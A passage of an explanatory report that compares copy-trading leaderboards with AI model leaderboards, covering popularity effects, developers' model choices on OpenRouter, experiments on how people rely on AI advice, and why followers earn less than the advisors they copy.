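In real data, popular leaders tend to attract more new followers. Deng and colleagues studied monthly changes in who followed whom on one of the largest social trading platforms. Their estimates imply that, with profit, volatility and other characteristics held constant, a leader with 100 more followers had roughly twice the odds of gaining any given new follower. This may be partly because popular leaders appear higher on the platform's lists or have qualities that the data don't capture.

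Salganik, Dodds and Watts solved that problem with an experiment. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor either to a group that saw nothing about other people's choices or to one of eight "worlds", which showed how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with all counts at zero, so differences between the worlds could only come from chance and from people influencing one another.

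Showing the download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. The songs that the group without counts judged best rarely did badly, and those it judged worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. Both effects were larger when the site listed songs in order of downloads than when it scattered them across a grid, so putting the popular songs first seems to have added to the effect of showing the counts.

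Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false popularity numbers in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They took a market with real download counts and reversed the order, so that visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false position, because visitors downloaded the supposed hits more and the supposed flops less. The very best songs recovered in the long run.

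The recovery probably depended on people being able to judge the songs by listening. A listener can learn most of what matters about a song in three minutes, but it takes years of returns to establish a leader's skill. If people rely on popularity most when they can't judge quality directly, false popularity should last longer in copy trading than in music. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have run the experiment with leaders.

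### Leaders who promote themselves

Leaders can also attract followers by talking to them. In the network that Deng and colleagues studied, leaders who wrote more posts, received more likes and answered more comments gained more new followers. Doubling the likes on a leader's posts was associated with about 45% higher odds of gaining a new follower. Criticism had a bigger effect than praise. When the share of negative words in other users' comments was ten percentage points higher, the odds were about 32% lower, while the same increase in positive words was associated with about 15% higher odds.

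The largest differences came from profile details that had almost nothing to do with trading. Leaders with a biography had about 20 times the odds of attracting a given follower, and leaders with a profile picture about 12 times. These figures surely exaggerate the effect of uploading a photograph, because people who want followers are more likely to fill in their profiles. Once followers had the leader's results to judge, pictures and biographies no longer predicted who stayed, though profit, volatility and communication still mattered.

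Posts do not seem to help people find better leaders. Ammann and Schaub (2020), in *Do Individual Investors Trade on Investment-related Internet Postings?*, found that followers copied a portfolio more after its owner posted a comment, but the comments did not predict better performance. The extra copying came mainly from followers whom researchers would usually consider unsophisticated. Leaders may post more when their results are good, which would explain some of this copying.

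A copy-trading leaderboard may therefore measure publicity as well as results. This is especially true of Bybit's default measure, since a leader who attracts followers by posting often can raise their total profit without trading any better.

### Which AI models developers use

OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of AI models through a single connection, records which models developers use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's usage figures up to December 2025, measured in tokens, with scores from the Artificial Analysis index. If developers chose models as TraderWagon's followers chose leaders, most tokens should have gone to the models with the highest scores.

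On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but half of all tokens went to models scoring about 0.44 or less, and nine-tenths to models scoring no more than about 0.6. Ten models accounted for about 60% of use, but they were not simply the ten with the best scores.

Part of the reason is that many jobs don't need the best model. The models people used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation. Different models also led in different kinds of work, and Google's led in just over half of the categories. People who pay for each token have a reason to settle for a model that is good enough, but copy traders have no obvious reason to settle for less profit.

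At almost any score, some models also cost up to a hundred times as much as others. When several companies hosted the same open model, which anyone can download and run, a 10% lower price was associated with about 11% more use. Some of that response was automatic, because OpenRouter picks a host using price and other attributes unless the developer names one. The marketplace's default partly determines the choice, as it does on the copy-trading platforms.

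New models could still win users quickly. The top ten models of December 2025 had only about 30% of use in September and none in February, before they existed. Programmers who used Claude switched to versions 3.7, 4 and 4.5 in turn, each time soon after the release. This switching looks like performance chasing, but it may be a sensible response to real improvements, since a model's score is far more reliable than a trader's monthly return.

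xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 shows that a model can take the lead without being the most capable. It was a fast, cheap coding model, and after its release in August 2025 xAI took substantial shares of use from both Google and Anthropic. By December it had displaced Anthropic's models as the favourite among programmers on OpenRouter. Developers who only wanted the highest benchmark score would have had no reason to switch to it.

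### Brand, habit and what is on offer

Developers' choices of AI model are sometimes hard to explain by score or price. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter from January to April 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived as a rival to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark and cost $1.25 per million tokens. Claude scored 60.4% without extended reasoning and cost $3, but developers still used it more than Gemini. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the benchmark missed, a better reputation, or a better fit with popular coding tools.

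That snapshot came too early to show lasting loyalty. Google initially limited how much developers could use the free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would have lowered its numbers. In Demirer and colleagues' longer series, Google's share rose to just over 40% by the middle of the year, while Anthropic's fell from a peak of 50%. A brand may slow the move to a better or cheaper model without preventing it.

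People seem to upgrade within a brand more readily than they switch brands. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that new models generally draw few of their users from rival companies. This doesn't fit the idea that users simply move to whichever company ranks first. Habit could explain it, but Claude's users could equally have had good reasons to prefer Claude. The researchers didn't randomly assign models to users, so they could only compare use before and after each release.

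Open models provide another test of reputation. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score, yet they accounted for only a quarter of use at the start and end of 2025, with a peak of 45% in August. Nagle and Yue found that developers kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and better, according to a summary in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025). Buyers may have trusted familiar names, but they may also have worried about privacy or support, or the scores may have missed real differences in quality.

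Larger companies may have little choice of model. Demirer and colleagues also studied firms that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service up to June 2025. OpenAI's were the only widely used models available there at the time, so a firm that bought only through Azure could not switch to Claude or Gemini when one of them took the lead. Slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month. For most of the others, one model accounted for more than 90% of use, which suggests that they were trying out alternatives rather than matching models to tasks.

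OpenRouter's leaderboard ranks models by how many tokens people use, and the company gives developers a 1% discount for letting it count their use. Demirer and colleagues call the rankings influential but don't measure the influence. In principle, the list could work like the download counts in the music experiment, with models attracting users because they are already popular. The rapid turnover in 2025 suggests that any such effect is too weak to keep a model on top for long.

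### Separating rank from quality and word of mouth

Even if high-ranking models always had the most users, people might not be following the ranking. They might try several models and prefer the best one without ever looking at a leaderboard. Caoui's study of Arena votes makes this plausible. The models there are anonymous, so brand and rank can't sway voters, but voters still tended to prefer answers from models with high benchmark scores. They also cared about tone and format, and in writing and casual conversation they tended to like answers less when the model scored highly on coding tests. Rank and use would therefore be correlated even if Arena and Artificial Analysis kept their results secret.

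There is also some evidence, though not much, from asking people how they choose. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited mainly through the University of Waterloo in Canada. Seven said they chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew or followed, and one put the share at 90%. Five had known little or nothing about AI leaderboards. One chose ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on among colleagues in the lab.

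The interviewees generally distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide. Those who worked on language technology also felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models, whatever they thought of the scores. In that field, a leaderboard can influence which models people choose by shaping what colleagues and reviewers expect.

Eight academics can't represent office workers, companies or the general public. But if computer scientists often don't know the leaderboards, most other users probably don't consult them regularly. Rankings could still influence these users indirectly. A colleague who recommends a model may have read a leaderboard or heard from someone who had, and an employer may use one to choose an assistant for the whole office. The interviews and usage data can't trace this indirect influence, so rankings could affect considerably more AI users than the number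 who look at them.

The method that Kaniel and Parham used on fund lists could help measure how much first place itself attracts users. When two models on Arena are within the margin of error, chance largely decides which one appears first. If the model in first place then gained many more users than its near-equal, its position would be the likely reason. But first place changes only a few times a year, often when a company launches a new model with heavy publicity. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could get a clearer answer by showing each new user its models in a random order and recording which ones they chose.

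## How copying changes the risks people take and the checks they make

People who see a ranked list of other people's profits may take risks they would otherwise refuse. People who rely on an advisor may also stop checking its decisions. The best evidence on risk comes from a laboratory version of copy trading. Most of the AI experiments study checking, and they test how people respond to a model's stated accuracy or its mistakes, not its rank.

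### An experiment with four assets

Apesteguia and colleagues ran the copy-trading experiment in 2017 with 176 students at Heidelberg University. They first offered each student a choice of four coin tosses to measure how much risk the student would take. The safest paid 8 euros for heads and 7.20 for tails, and the riskiest paid 20.80 or 0.80. More than 60% of the students chose the second-safest, and only three chose the riskiest.

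Each student then invested in one of four assets, which all started at a price of 100 and lasted up to 40 periods. Students could sell at any time. They knew the odds and could simulate as many price paths as they liked before choosing. The averages in the last column follow from the odds.

| Asset | Change per period (equal chances) | Chance per period of a permanent crash to 50 | Average final price if held throughout |
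|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | 100 |
| B | Up 5% or down 4% | None | 122 |
| C | Up 5.5% or down 3% | 1% | 127 |
| D | Up 10% or down 3% | 4% | 118 |

Asset D offered the largest possible gains but was a poor bet on average. Holding it for all 40 periods carried an 80% chance of a crash, and even the best rule for when to sell would raise its average to only about 119.

Everyone invested twice. In the second round, 80 students simply chose again. Another 48 first saw what those 80 had chosen and earned in their first round, sorted from highest profit to lowest and shown five at a time. The last 48 saw the same list with a copy button beside each entry. Anyone who pressed the button received whatever the copied student had earned in the second round, which the list did not show.

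| Group | Chose D in round one | Chose D in round two | Switched to D, among those who first avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list (80 people) | 15% | 32.5% | 26% |
| Ranked list (48) | 23% | 47.9% | 43% |
| Ranked list and copy button (48) | 31% | 65%, counting copiers | About 60%, counting copiers |

In the group with the button, 17 students (35%) copied someone. Twelve of them copied the top earner, and 15 copied a person who had chosen D in the first round. Apesteguia and colleagues added those 15 to the 16 students who picked D themselves, for a total of 31 of 48 (65%). Judging by the coin tosses, only one student in this group should have wanted D.

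These figures come from the 2018 working paper. *Management Science* published the study in 2020. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer's *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019) has the same counts of students who chose D when they made their own second choice (26 of 80, 23 of 48 and 16 of 31). In the published abstract, Apesteguia and colleagues still conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk taking, but they dropped an earlier statement that it reduces investors' welfare.

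The appendix also shows that the groups differed before anyone saw a list. In the first round, students who would later get the copy button were already twice as likely to choose D as those who would get no list. The last column of the table allows for this by counting only people who had avoided D at first. In groups this small, the difference between 43% with the list alone and 26% with no list could still be due to chance. The combined effect of the list and the button is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

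### Why the riskiest asset reached the top

Students who chose D could reach the top through luck, like the gamblers in the earlier example. Someone who held D to the end had about a 17% chance of finishing above 250, compared with about 3% for C and 0.3% for B. The first screen therefore tends to show people who chose D and escaped a crash, and those who crashed are much further down.

Students with the copy button were less likely to read far down the list. In that group, 29% stopped after the first five names, compared with 4% of those who had the list without the button. About 40% of students with the button looked at the five lowest earners, compared with more than 54% of those without it. The button seems to have reduced checking as well as increased risk-taking, perhaps because students who meant to copy the top earner saw no reason to read on.

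The students who saw the list also held D for longer, about 21 periods on average, compared with about 11 for those who didn't see it. The chance of a crash is 58% over 21 periods and 36% over 11. Counting only which asset people chose therefore misses part of the extra risk.

Cautious students copied more. Those who chose a coin toss one step safer were about 33 percentage points more likely to copy, although the evidence was weaker once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. The experiment didn't test students' reasons, but cautious students may have seen copying as a way to avoid making a risky decision themselves. If so, copy trading attracts some of the people least suited to its risks.

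### What the experiment leaves open

The copiers didn't do badly, because the top earner, whom 12 of the 17 had copied, switched to the safer asset B in the second round and made a good profit. The copy-button group had the highest average earnings of the three groups. At most 21 of the 48 can have held D, so the 65% measures the risk that people apparently meant to take. A copier takes on the leader's future decisions, to which the leader's past choices are only a guide.

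Apesteguia and colleagues correctly argue that one lucky outcome doesn't make a bad bet good. But because of that outcome, the experiment provides no evidence that copiers lose money. The students also had no savings at stake and earned less than 12 euros each on average.

The effect might be larger on real platforms, because people there may believe the top leader is skilled, while everyone in the laboratory knew the odds and could see that profits depended heavily on luck. But real followers can also spread their money over several leaders, and some platforms show a risk score for each leader, which might make the effect smaller.

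The effect on risk-taking also depends on what information people see. Apesteguia and colleagues cite an earlier market experiment in which seeing other traders' portfolios made people take less risk. They suggest that participants also learned what would have happened if other outcomes had occurred, which made safer portfolios look more attractive. A list that showed how often each strategy fails might have a similar effect.

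Records from real trading reveal another kind of risk that a leaderboard can hide. Pelster and Romero Gonzalez (2016), in *Social media interactions and biases in investment decisions*, analysed about 26.5 million trades on eToro from 2012. About 85% of traders won more often than they lost, but for about 90% the average gain was smaller than the average loss. If a trader's average gain is a fraction u of the average loss, and all trades are the same size, the trader breaks even only with

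share of winning trades = 1 / (1 + u)

For about 45% of traders, the average gain was less than a fifth of the average loss, so they had to win more than 83% of their trades to break even. Some platforms let followers sort leaders by the percentage of profitable trades. Followers who do this could easily pick someone who makes many small gains and occasionally takes a very large loss.

The same records show that followers largely defer to the traders they copy. Automatic copies made up 77.7% of all trades, while trades that people copied by hand made up 1.4%. These shares overstate how many more people copied automatically than by hand, because one decision to copy automatically can produce hundreds of trades.

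### Stated accuracy and trust in a model

AI users can check each answer before acting on it, but they might not bother if the AI has a high score. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested a similar idea with 1,994 online workers in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*.

The workers read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one participant wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some were told at the start that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others received no figure. Every group saw the same model predictions, so any difference between groups in how often they followed the model came from the accuracy figure.

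Workers who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The effect was modest, with the stated accuracy accounting for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. After that, the accuracy stated at the start accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

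Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied the model's track record. After seeing a perfect record, people still followed a model more if they had first read a stated score of 90% rather than 60%. After a record of 55%, that difference was no longer detectable, but a wider gap in stated scores, 90% against 50%, still had an effect. Experience with a model weakens the influence of its published score, but a high score can still lead people to follow the model more after they have seen it perform poorly.

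In everyday use, nobody tells people that their assistant got 16 of its last 20 answers right. They have to spot the errors themselves, and an error they miss looks like a correct answer. Published scores might therefore influence people for longer outside the laboratory than in it. This is an inference. Applying the findings to rankings is another, because Yin and colleagues showed people a percentage rather than a rank. First place could influence people more than a percentage because it is easier to remember, or less because it doesn't show how often the model is right.

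Explaining the percentage better may not help much. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

Even a clear track record can have surprisingly little effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

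If people had expected the success rates they had just seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids fell by 6 cents while its value fell by 20, and they undervalued the most reliable tool the most. Some may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their ability, and others because they disliked gambling. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that people always trust AI too much.

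### Following an AI model that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people do when an assistant confidently gives them a wrong answer, using seven reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

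People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those with access were also about 12 percentage points more confident, even though roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

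The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. The drop in correct answers from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm, since it compares people with and without the chatbot on the same puzzles.

Other experiments have found much less overreliance, or acceptance of wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer abandoned it because of the AI's advice only 1.7% of the time. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, which is called underreliance.

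These rates aren't directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's, because a team that already has the right answer has a good reason to resist. Wrong advice was harder to resist when both systems gave it, and it misled more than 10% of the teams that had started out right. Teams failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time when one system agreed with their wrong answer.

People may be least able to judge an AI's answer on hard questions, when they most need to. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI answered 46 correctly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 questions. On the other 76, it produced no statistically significant gain, and people who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not. But accuracy on those 76 did not fall, so the AI's errors probably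 replaced mistakes people would have made without it.

### When following without checking makes sense

Shaw and Nave's own figures show that it can be sensible to follow an advisor that sometimes errs. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, access to it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people still scored slightly higher on average with it than alone.

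Suppose someone can answer 60% of questions correctly alone, and is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is. They accept 93% of the AI's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, as in the first experiment, and use their own answer otherwise. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they score 89%, slightly less than the 90% they would get by accepting everything. With an AI that is right half the time, they score 55%, less than the 60% they would get by ignoring it.

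*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Accepting most of an AI's advice can help when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if the person is poor at spotting errors, but it can hurt when the person is more accurate. Choosing a high-ranked model and deferring to it can therefore be justified if the ranking is valid for the user's task.

People can achieve high accuracy by always following an accurate advisor, but this doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate only if people can make that distinction, and treats following an accurate system throughout as mere compliance. If the advisor gets worse, or the user moves to a task that it handles badly, someone who has only been complying will go on following it.

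Shaw and Nave found that people can learn to better distinguish a chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones. In their third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. At those rates, the person in the example would score 61% with the weaker AI instead of 55%.

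The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Yin and colleagues had found that a bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction made no detectable difference to how often people followed the model, which suggests that feedback accounted for most of the effect. But the tasks were different, and both bonuses were tiny compared with what a follower can lose on a trading platform.

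### Does trust reduce checking?

A high rank could increase trust, and greater trust could reduce checking, but the evidence for the second link is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow its errors. But the researchers didn't assign people to different levels of trust, so other differences between participants could explain the pattern.

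*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) tested whether people would put back steps that researchers had removed from an AI's plans. People who received the incomplete advice included fewer of the missing steps than people who planned without it, but their confidence in the AI didn't predict how many they included. *PaperTrail* (2026), a small test of an interface that shows the evidence behind an AI's claims, found that the interface lowered people's trust in the model without significantly changing how much they relied on it.

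People may skip checks because checking takes effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload as reasons, apart from trust, that people rely on AI. If effort is the main reason, users of the twentieth-ranked model may check its answers as rarely as users of the first. A model's rank would then affect which errors people receive more than how many of those errors they catch.

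### Bolder answers and wider permissions

In the copy-trading experiment, taking more risk meant a larger chance of a crash. Outside finance, it could mean giving a definite answer when admitting ignorance would be safer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid for accuracy.

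This is the closest parallel to the shift towards asset D, but the resemblance is limited. The researchers designed their questions so that the AI was almost always wrong, and they did not test whether the effect is as strong when its advice is usually right. With a reliable AI, answering more often could be the better choice. The experiment also tested the effect of receiving advice, not of seeing a model at the top of a list.

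For AI agents, taking more risk could mean granting wider permissions, such as letting an agent change shared files or spend money without approval. A high rank might encourage people to do this, but no experiment described here tested it, so the idea is a conjecture. The possible cost is easier to work out:

expected loss per task = chance of a serious error × damage it causes

Suppose a user switches from an agent that makes a serious error in 4% of tasks to a higher-ranked one that does so in 1%. Reassured by the ranking, the user gives the new agent access to files where an error does ten times as much damage. The expected loss per task is then 2.5 times what it was, even though the new agent is more reliable.

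## What followers earn compared with the advisor they copied

People who copy a leader rarely earn what the leaderboard showed. The follower gap is the difference between an advisor's published result and what followers earn. In copy trading, it comes from luck that doesn't last, followers investing late, fees, worse prices and, for very popular advisors, too much money invested in the same opportunities. Only some of these causes apply to AI advisors.

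### How a 60% gain can become 13%

Suppose a leader advertises a gain of 60% last year, and a follower puts in 10,000 dollars on 1 January. Much of the 60% was luck, and this year the leader gains 20%. The follower's copies go through slightly after the leader's trades, at worse prices, which costs the follower 0.1% of the account each time the leader opens and closes a position. If that happens 50 times in the year, the follower's gain falls to about 14%. The leader then takes a tenth of the profit, which leaves about 12.7%, or 1,270 dollars.

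Luck accounts for 40 of the 47 points in this gap, so the follower would have lost those 40 points even if copying had been free and exact.

A second follower joins on 1 July. The leader is up 25% by then and loses 4% over the rest of the year. With half as many trades to copy, this follower finishes about 6% down, while the leader's page shows a 20% gain for the year.

### Money that arrives after the gains

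The second follower's problem grows when most of the money arrives late. Published returns are normally time-weighted, so they show what a single sum would have earned if it had stayed invested throughout. An advisor who gains 50% and then loses 20% reports a gain of 20%, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

Suppose followers had 10,000 dollars with this advisor at the start and added 90,000 after the gain. The first sum grows to 15,000 dollars, bringing the total to 105,000, and the 20% loss then reduces it to 84,000. The followers have lost 16% of the 100,000 dollars they put in, while the advisor truthfully reports a 20% gain.

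A money-weighted return takes account of when the money arrived. It is the constant rate r at which the followers' payments would have grown into their final balance:

10,000 × (1 + r)² + 90,000 × (1 + r) = 84,000

The solution is a loss of 14.7% per period. The advisor's time-weighted return was 9.5% per period, since 1.095² is about 1.2.

Money tends to arrive late on copy-trading platforms. In *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios?*, Röder and Walter (2019) studied more than 5,300 portfolios and found that money followed raw past returns rather than risk-adjusted returns. In *The Impact of Internet Postings on Individual Investors* (2017), an earlier version of their study of comments, Ammann and Schaub found that leaders posted more after good results. These posts add to the delay because they attract money and tend to reach followers after the gains have happened.

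The best measurements of late arrival come from ordinary funds. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026), Morningstar's annual study, covered nearly 23,000 American mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which investors buy and sell like shares) over the ten years to the end of 2025. The funds returned 9.9% a year, while the average dollar in them earned 8.7%. Over ten years, $10,000 would grow to about $25,700 at the higher rate and $23,000 at the lower one. The figures include funds that closed during the decade, so they don't leave out the failures.

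The gap was 0.4 percentage points a year in the least volatile fifth of funds and 2.1 points in the most volatile fifth. Copy trading often involves volatile assets, so the most volatile funds may be the more relevant comparison. The first bitcoin ETFs gained 8.5% a year from January 2024 to June 2026, but the average dollar invested in them lost about 5.8% a year. Investors put in the most money after bitcoin had already risen sharply, and some sold during the later fall.

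Investors who buy in late don't always do worse than the fund. Over three years, the average dollar in an ETF that doubles the daily movements of Google's shares earned nearly 24 percentage points a year more than the fund itself. But in a similar ETF based on the crypto exchange Coinbase, the average dollar lost more than 38% a year while the fund gained 47.6%.

### Why the gap overstates bad timing

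A gap between investors' returns and those of the advisor they copied can appear even when chasing returns does no harm, so the gap alone doesn't show that investors would be richer if they stopped.

Suppose an advisor has an equal chance of gaining 50% or losing 20% each year, whatever happened the year before. As in the earlier example, followers start with $10,000 and add $90,000 only if the first year brings a gain.

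| Results in the two years | Advisor's return per year | Followers' money-weighted return per year |
|---|---|---|
| +50%, +50% | 50% | 50% |
| +50%, −20% | 9.5% | −14.7% |
| −20%, +50% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| −20%, −20% | −20% | −20% |
| Average | 12.3% | 6.2% |

The average gap is about six percentage points a year, even though the extra 90,000 dollars have an expected return of 15%, the same as all other money in every year. Followers neither gained nor lost by waiting for a good result. The gap appears because the calculation compares their returns with a record that includes a good year from before most of their money arrived.

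Hayley (2014), in *Hindsight Effects in Dollar-Weighted Returns*, worked out a correction for this effect. With this correction, investors in mainstream American shares lost very little to bad timing. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds’ Returns*, similarly estimated that bad timing reduced investors' returns by about 0.10 percentage points a year, not the 1.2 points Morningstar reported in 2025.

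Such corrections depend on an assumption about the average return investors could have expected. *Further Biases in Using Dollar-Weighted Returns to Infer Investment Timing Effects* (2019) reports that Hayley's results were sensitive to this choice, but that the timing effect stayed close to zero over a range of assumptions. Riley, one of the newer study's four researchers, applies the conclusion to fund investors as a whole in an article about the study, *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?* (2026). Some people, and investors in some funds, may still lose a lot through bad timing.

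The disagreement with Morningstar is smaller than the headlines suggest. Ptak warns against treating the gap as proof of "dumb money" and points out that even sensible habits, such as investing part of every pay cheque, can create a gap.

A money-weighted return still correctly describes what the average follower's dollar earned. Researchers need to compare followers' returns after they joined with what they could have earned elsewhere to find out whether following harmed them. In the timing example, the 90,000 dollars invested late lost 18,000. That is a real loss for someone who would otherwise have kept the money in a savings account, but it is unrelated to the 50% gain they missed. No published study appears to have applied Hayley's correction to a copy-trading platform.

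### Fees and worse prices

A profit share can cost a follower much more than the stated percentage of their overall profit. On TraderWagon, according to Kawai and colleagues, leaders received 10% of the profit whenever a follower closed a position at a gain. Suppose a follower makes 100 dollars on each of ten copied trades and loses 100 on each of nine others. The trades earn 100 dollars overall, but the leader receives 10% of the 1,000 dollars gained on the winning trades, which is also 100 dollars, so the follower earns nothing.

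Some platforms avoid this by charging only when the account rises above its previous highest value, so the leader has to make up for losses before earning another fee.

The cost of delay depends on how often the leader trades. If delay costs a follower, for illustration, 0.1% for each position opened and closed, ten positions a year cost about 1% of the account, and 200 cost about 18%. The leader doesn't pay this cost, so it won't appear in the published return. The true figure should be lower than 0.1% in busy markets and higher for assets that few people trade.

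Frequent trading by a leader seems to be a bad sign, even before counting the costs of copying it. Dorfleitner, Fischer and colleagues (2018) found in *To follow or not to follow* that leaders who traded very actively tended to have lower returns.

### When followers' money removes the advantage

A skilled investor can also attract too much money. Someone who finds cheap shares in a few small companies can invest a million dollars in them without raising the price much. With a billion, the investor would push up the price while buying or have to move on to less promising shares.

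Berk and Green (2004) built a model around this limit in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In a simple version of it,

followers' expected advantage = a − c × q − f

where a is the manager's advantage over the market on the first dollar, q is the amount invested, c is how quickly size erodes the advantage, and f is the fee. Investors keep adding money as long as the result is positive, so the fund grows until

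q = (a − f) / c

Suppose a manager can beat the market by 6% a year on a small sum, loses one percentage point of that advantage for every 100 million dollars under management, and charges 1%. Investors will add money until the fund reaches 500 million dollars, when they expect only to match the market after the fee. If they decide after a good year that the manager's advantage on a small sum is 7%, they will add another 100 million dollars, which will remove the extra point.

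In this model, performance chasing is sensible, and it is also why good performance doesn't last. The model therefore offers an explanation other than luck for the weak persistence of mutual fund performance. A manager may still be highly skilled after the fund stops beating the market.

Capacity probably matters much less in copy trading. Followers had committed about 10,000 dollars to the average followed portfolio on TraderWagon and Bybit, and between 3 million and 8 million dollars in total on TraderWagon. TraderWagon sent their orders to Binance, the largest online market for cryptocurrency derivatives. These sums would hardly affect prices there, although copies of a trade in a little-used currency might. The platforms also limit how many people can copy each leader, so latecomers may be unable to copy a popular one.

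Berk and Green's model predicts that followers will match the market after fees. It doesn't explain why followers would lose money or fall well behind the market, so such results need another explanation.

### What copied trades earned

An early study of eToro was fairly encouraging about copying. *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, by Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, analysed 5.8 million trades from August 2010 to January 2012. The average trade lost 2.8% of the money placed on it, and only 16% of users made a profit. But in euro–dollar trading, which made up most of the activity, automatically copied trades made a small average profit and did better than trades people chose for themselves.

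A profitable average trade doesn't mean most followers made money. A $5 trade has the same weight in the average as a $5,000 trade, and a follower who copied hundreds of small trades has far more weight than one who copied a few.

Pan and colleagues also simulated strategies that divided money equally among the top leaders each day. Copying either the ten leaders with the most followers or the ten with the highest past returns was profitable. With 50 leaders, only the strategy based on past returns still made a statistically significant profit, and with 100, neither did. Among the 300 most popular leaders, popularity had little relation to returns except at the very top.

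Dorfleitner and colleagues found that choosing the leaders with the highest accumulated returns led to large losses. Results improved when the researchers chose leaders by Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe interest rate by the volatility of returns. Only more sophisticated strategies that took account of the risks in leaders' portfolios made money. After transaction costs, none of them beat a benchmark, based on Carhart's research, that allows for market movements, momentum and the kinds of company held.

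The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Pan and colleagues compared copied trades with those of amateurs who were mostly losing money, while Dorfleitner and colleagues also used a market benchmark. Someone could do better by copying than by trading alone, and better still by buying an index fund, which holds the whole market.

Followers on a third platform did about as well as if they had chosen leaders at random. Ammann and Schaub used data from 2013 and 2014 covering 2,161 portfolios run by 1,314 people and about 234 million euros of followers' transactions. Trades that followers made after a leader posted a comment performed about as well as their other trades, and both tended to trail common benchmarks.

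In the 2017 version, Ammann and Schaub tested followers' choices more directly by weighting each portfolio by how much followers had invested in it. The result was about the same as when they weighted all portfolios equally, so followers picked leaders about as well as chance would. The main problem was that the leaders as a group tended to trail the market, not that followers chose badly among them.

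Spreading money over several leaders seems to limit losses. In *To Mirror or Not to Mirror*, a thesis on eToro, Lu (2017) found that followers who copied several leaders at once and regularly switched between them avoided large losses but did not earn outstanding gains. Lu compared them to investors who track the market. This fits the evidence that luck strongly affects each leader's results, since good and bad luck partly cancel out across a group.

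### Bybit's Gold leaders

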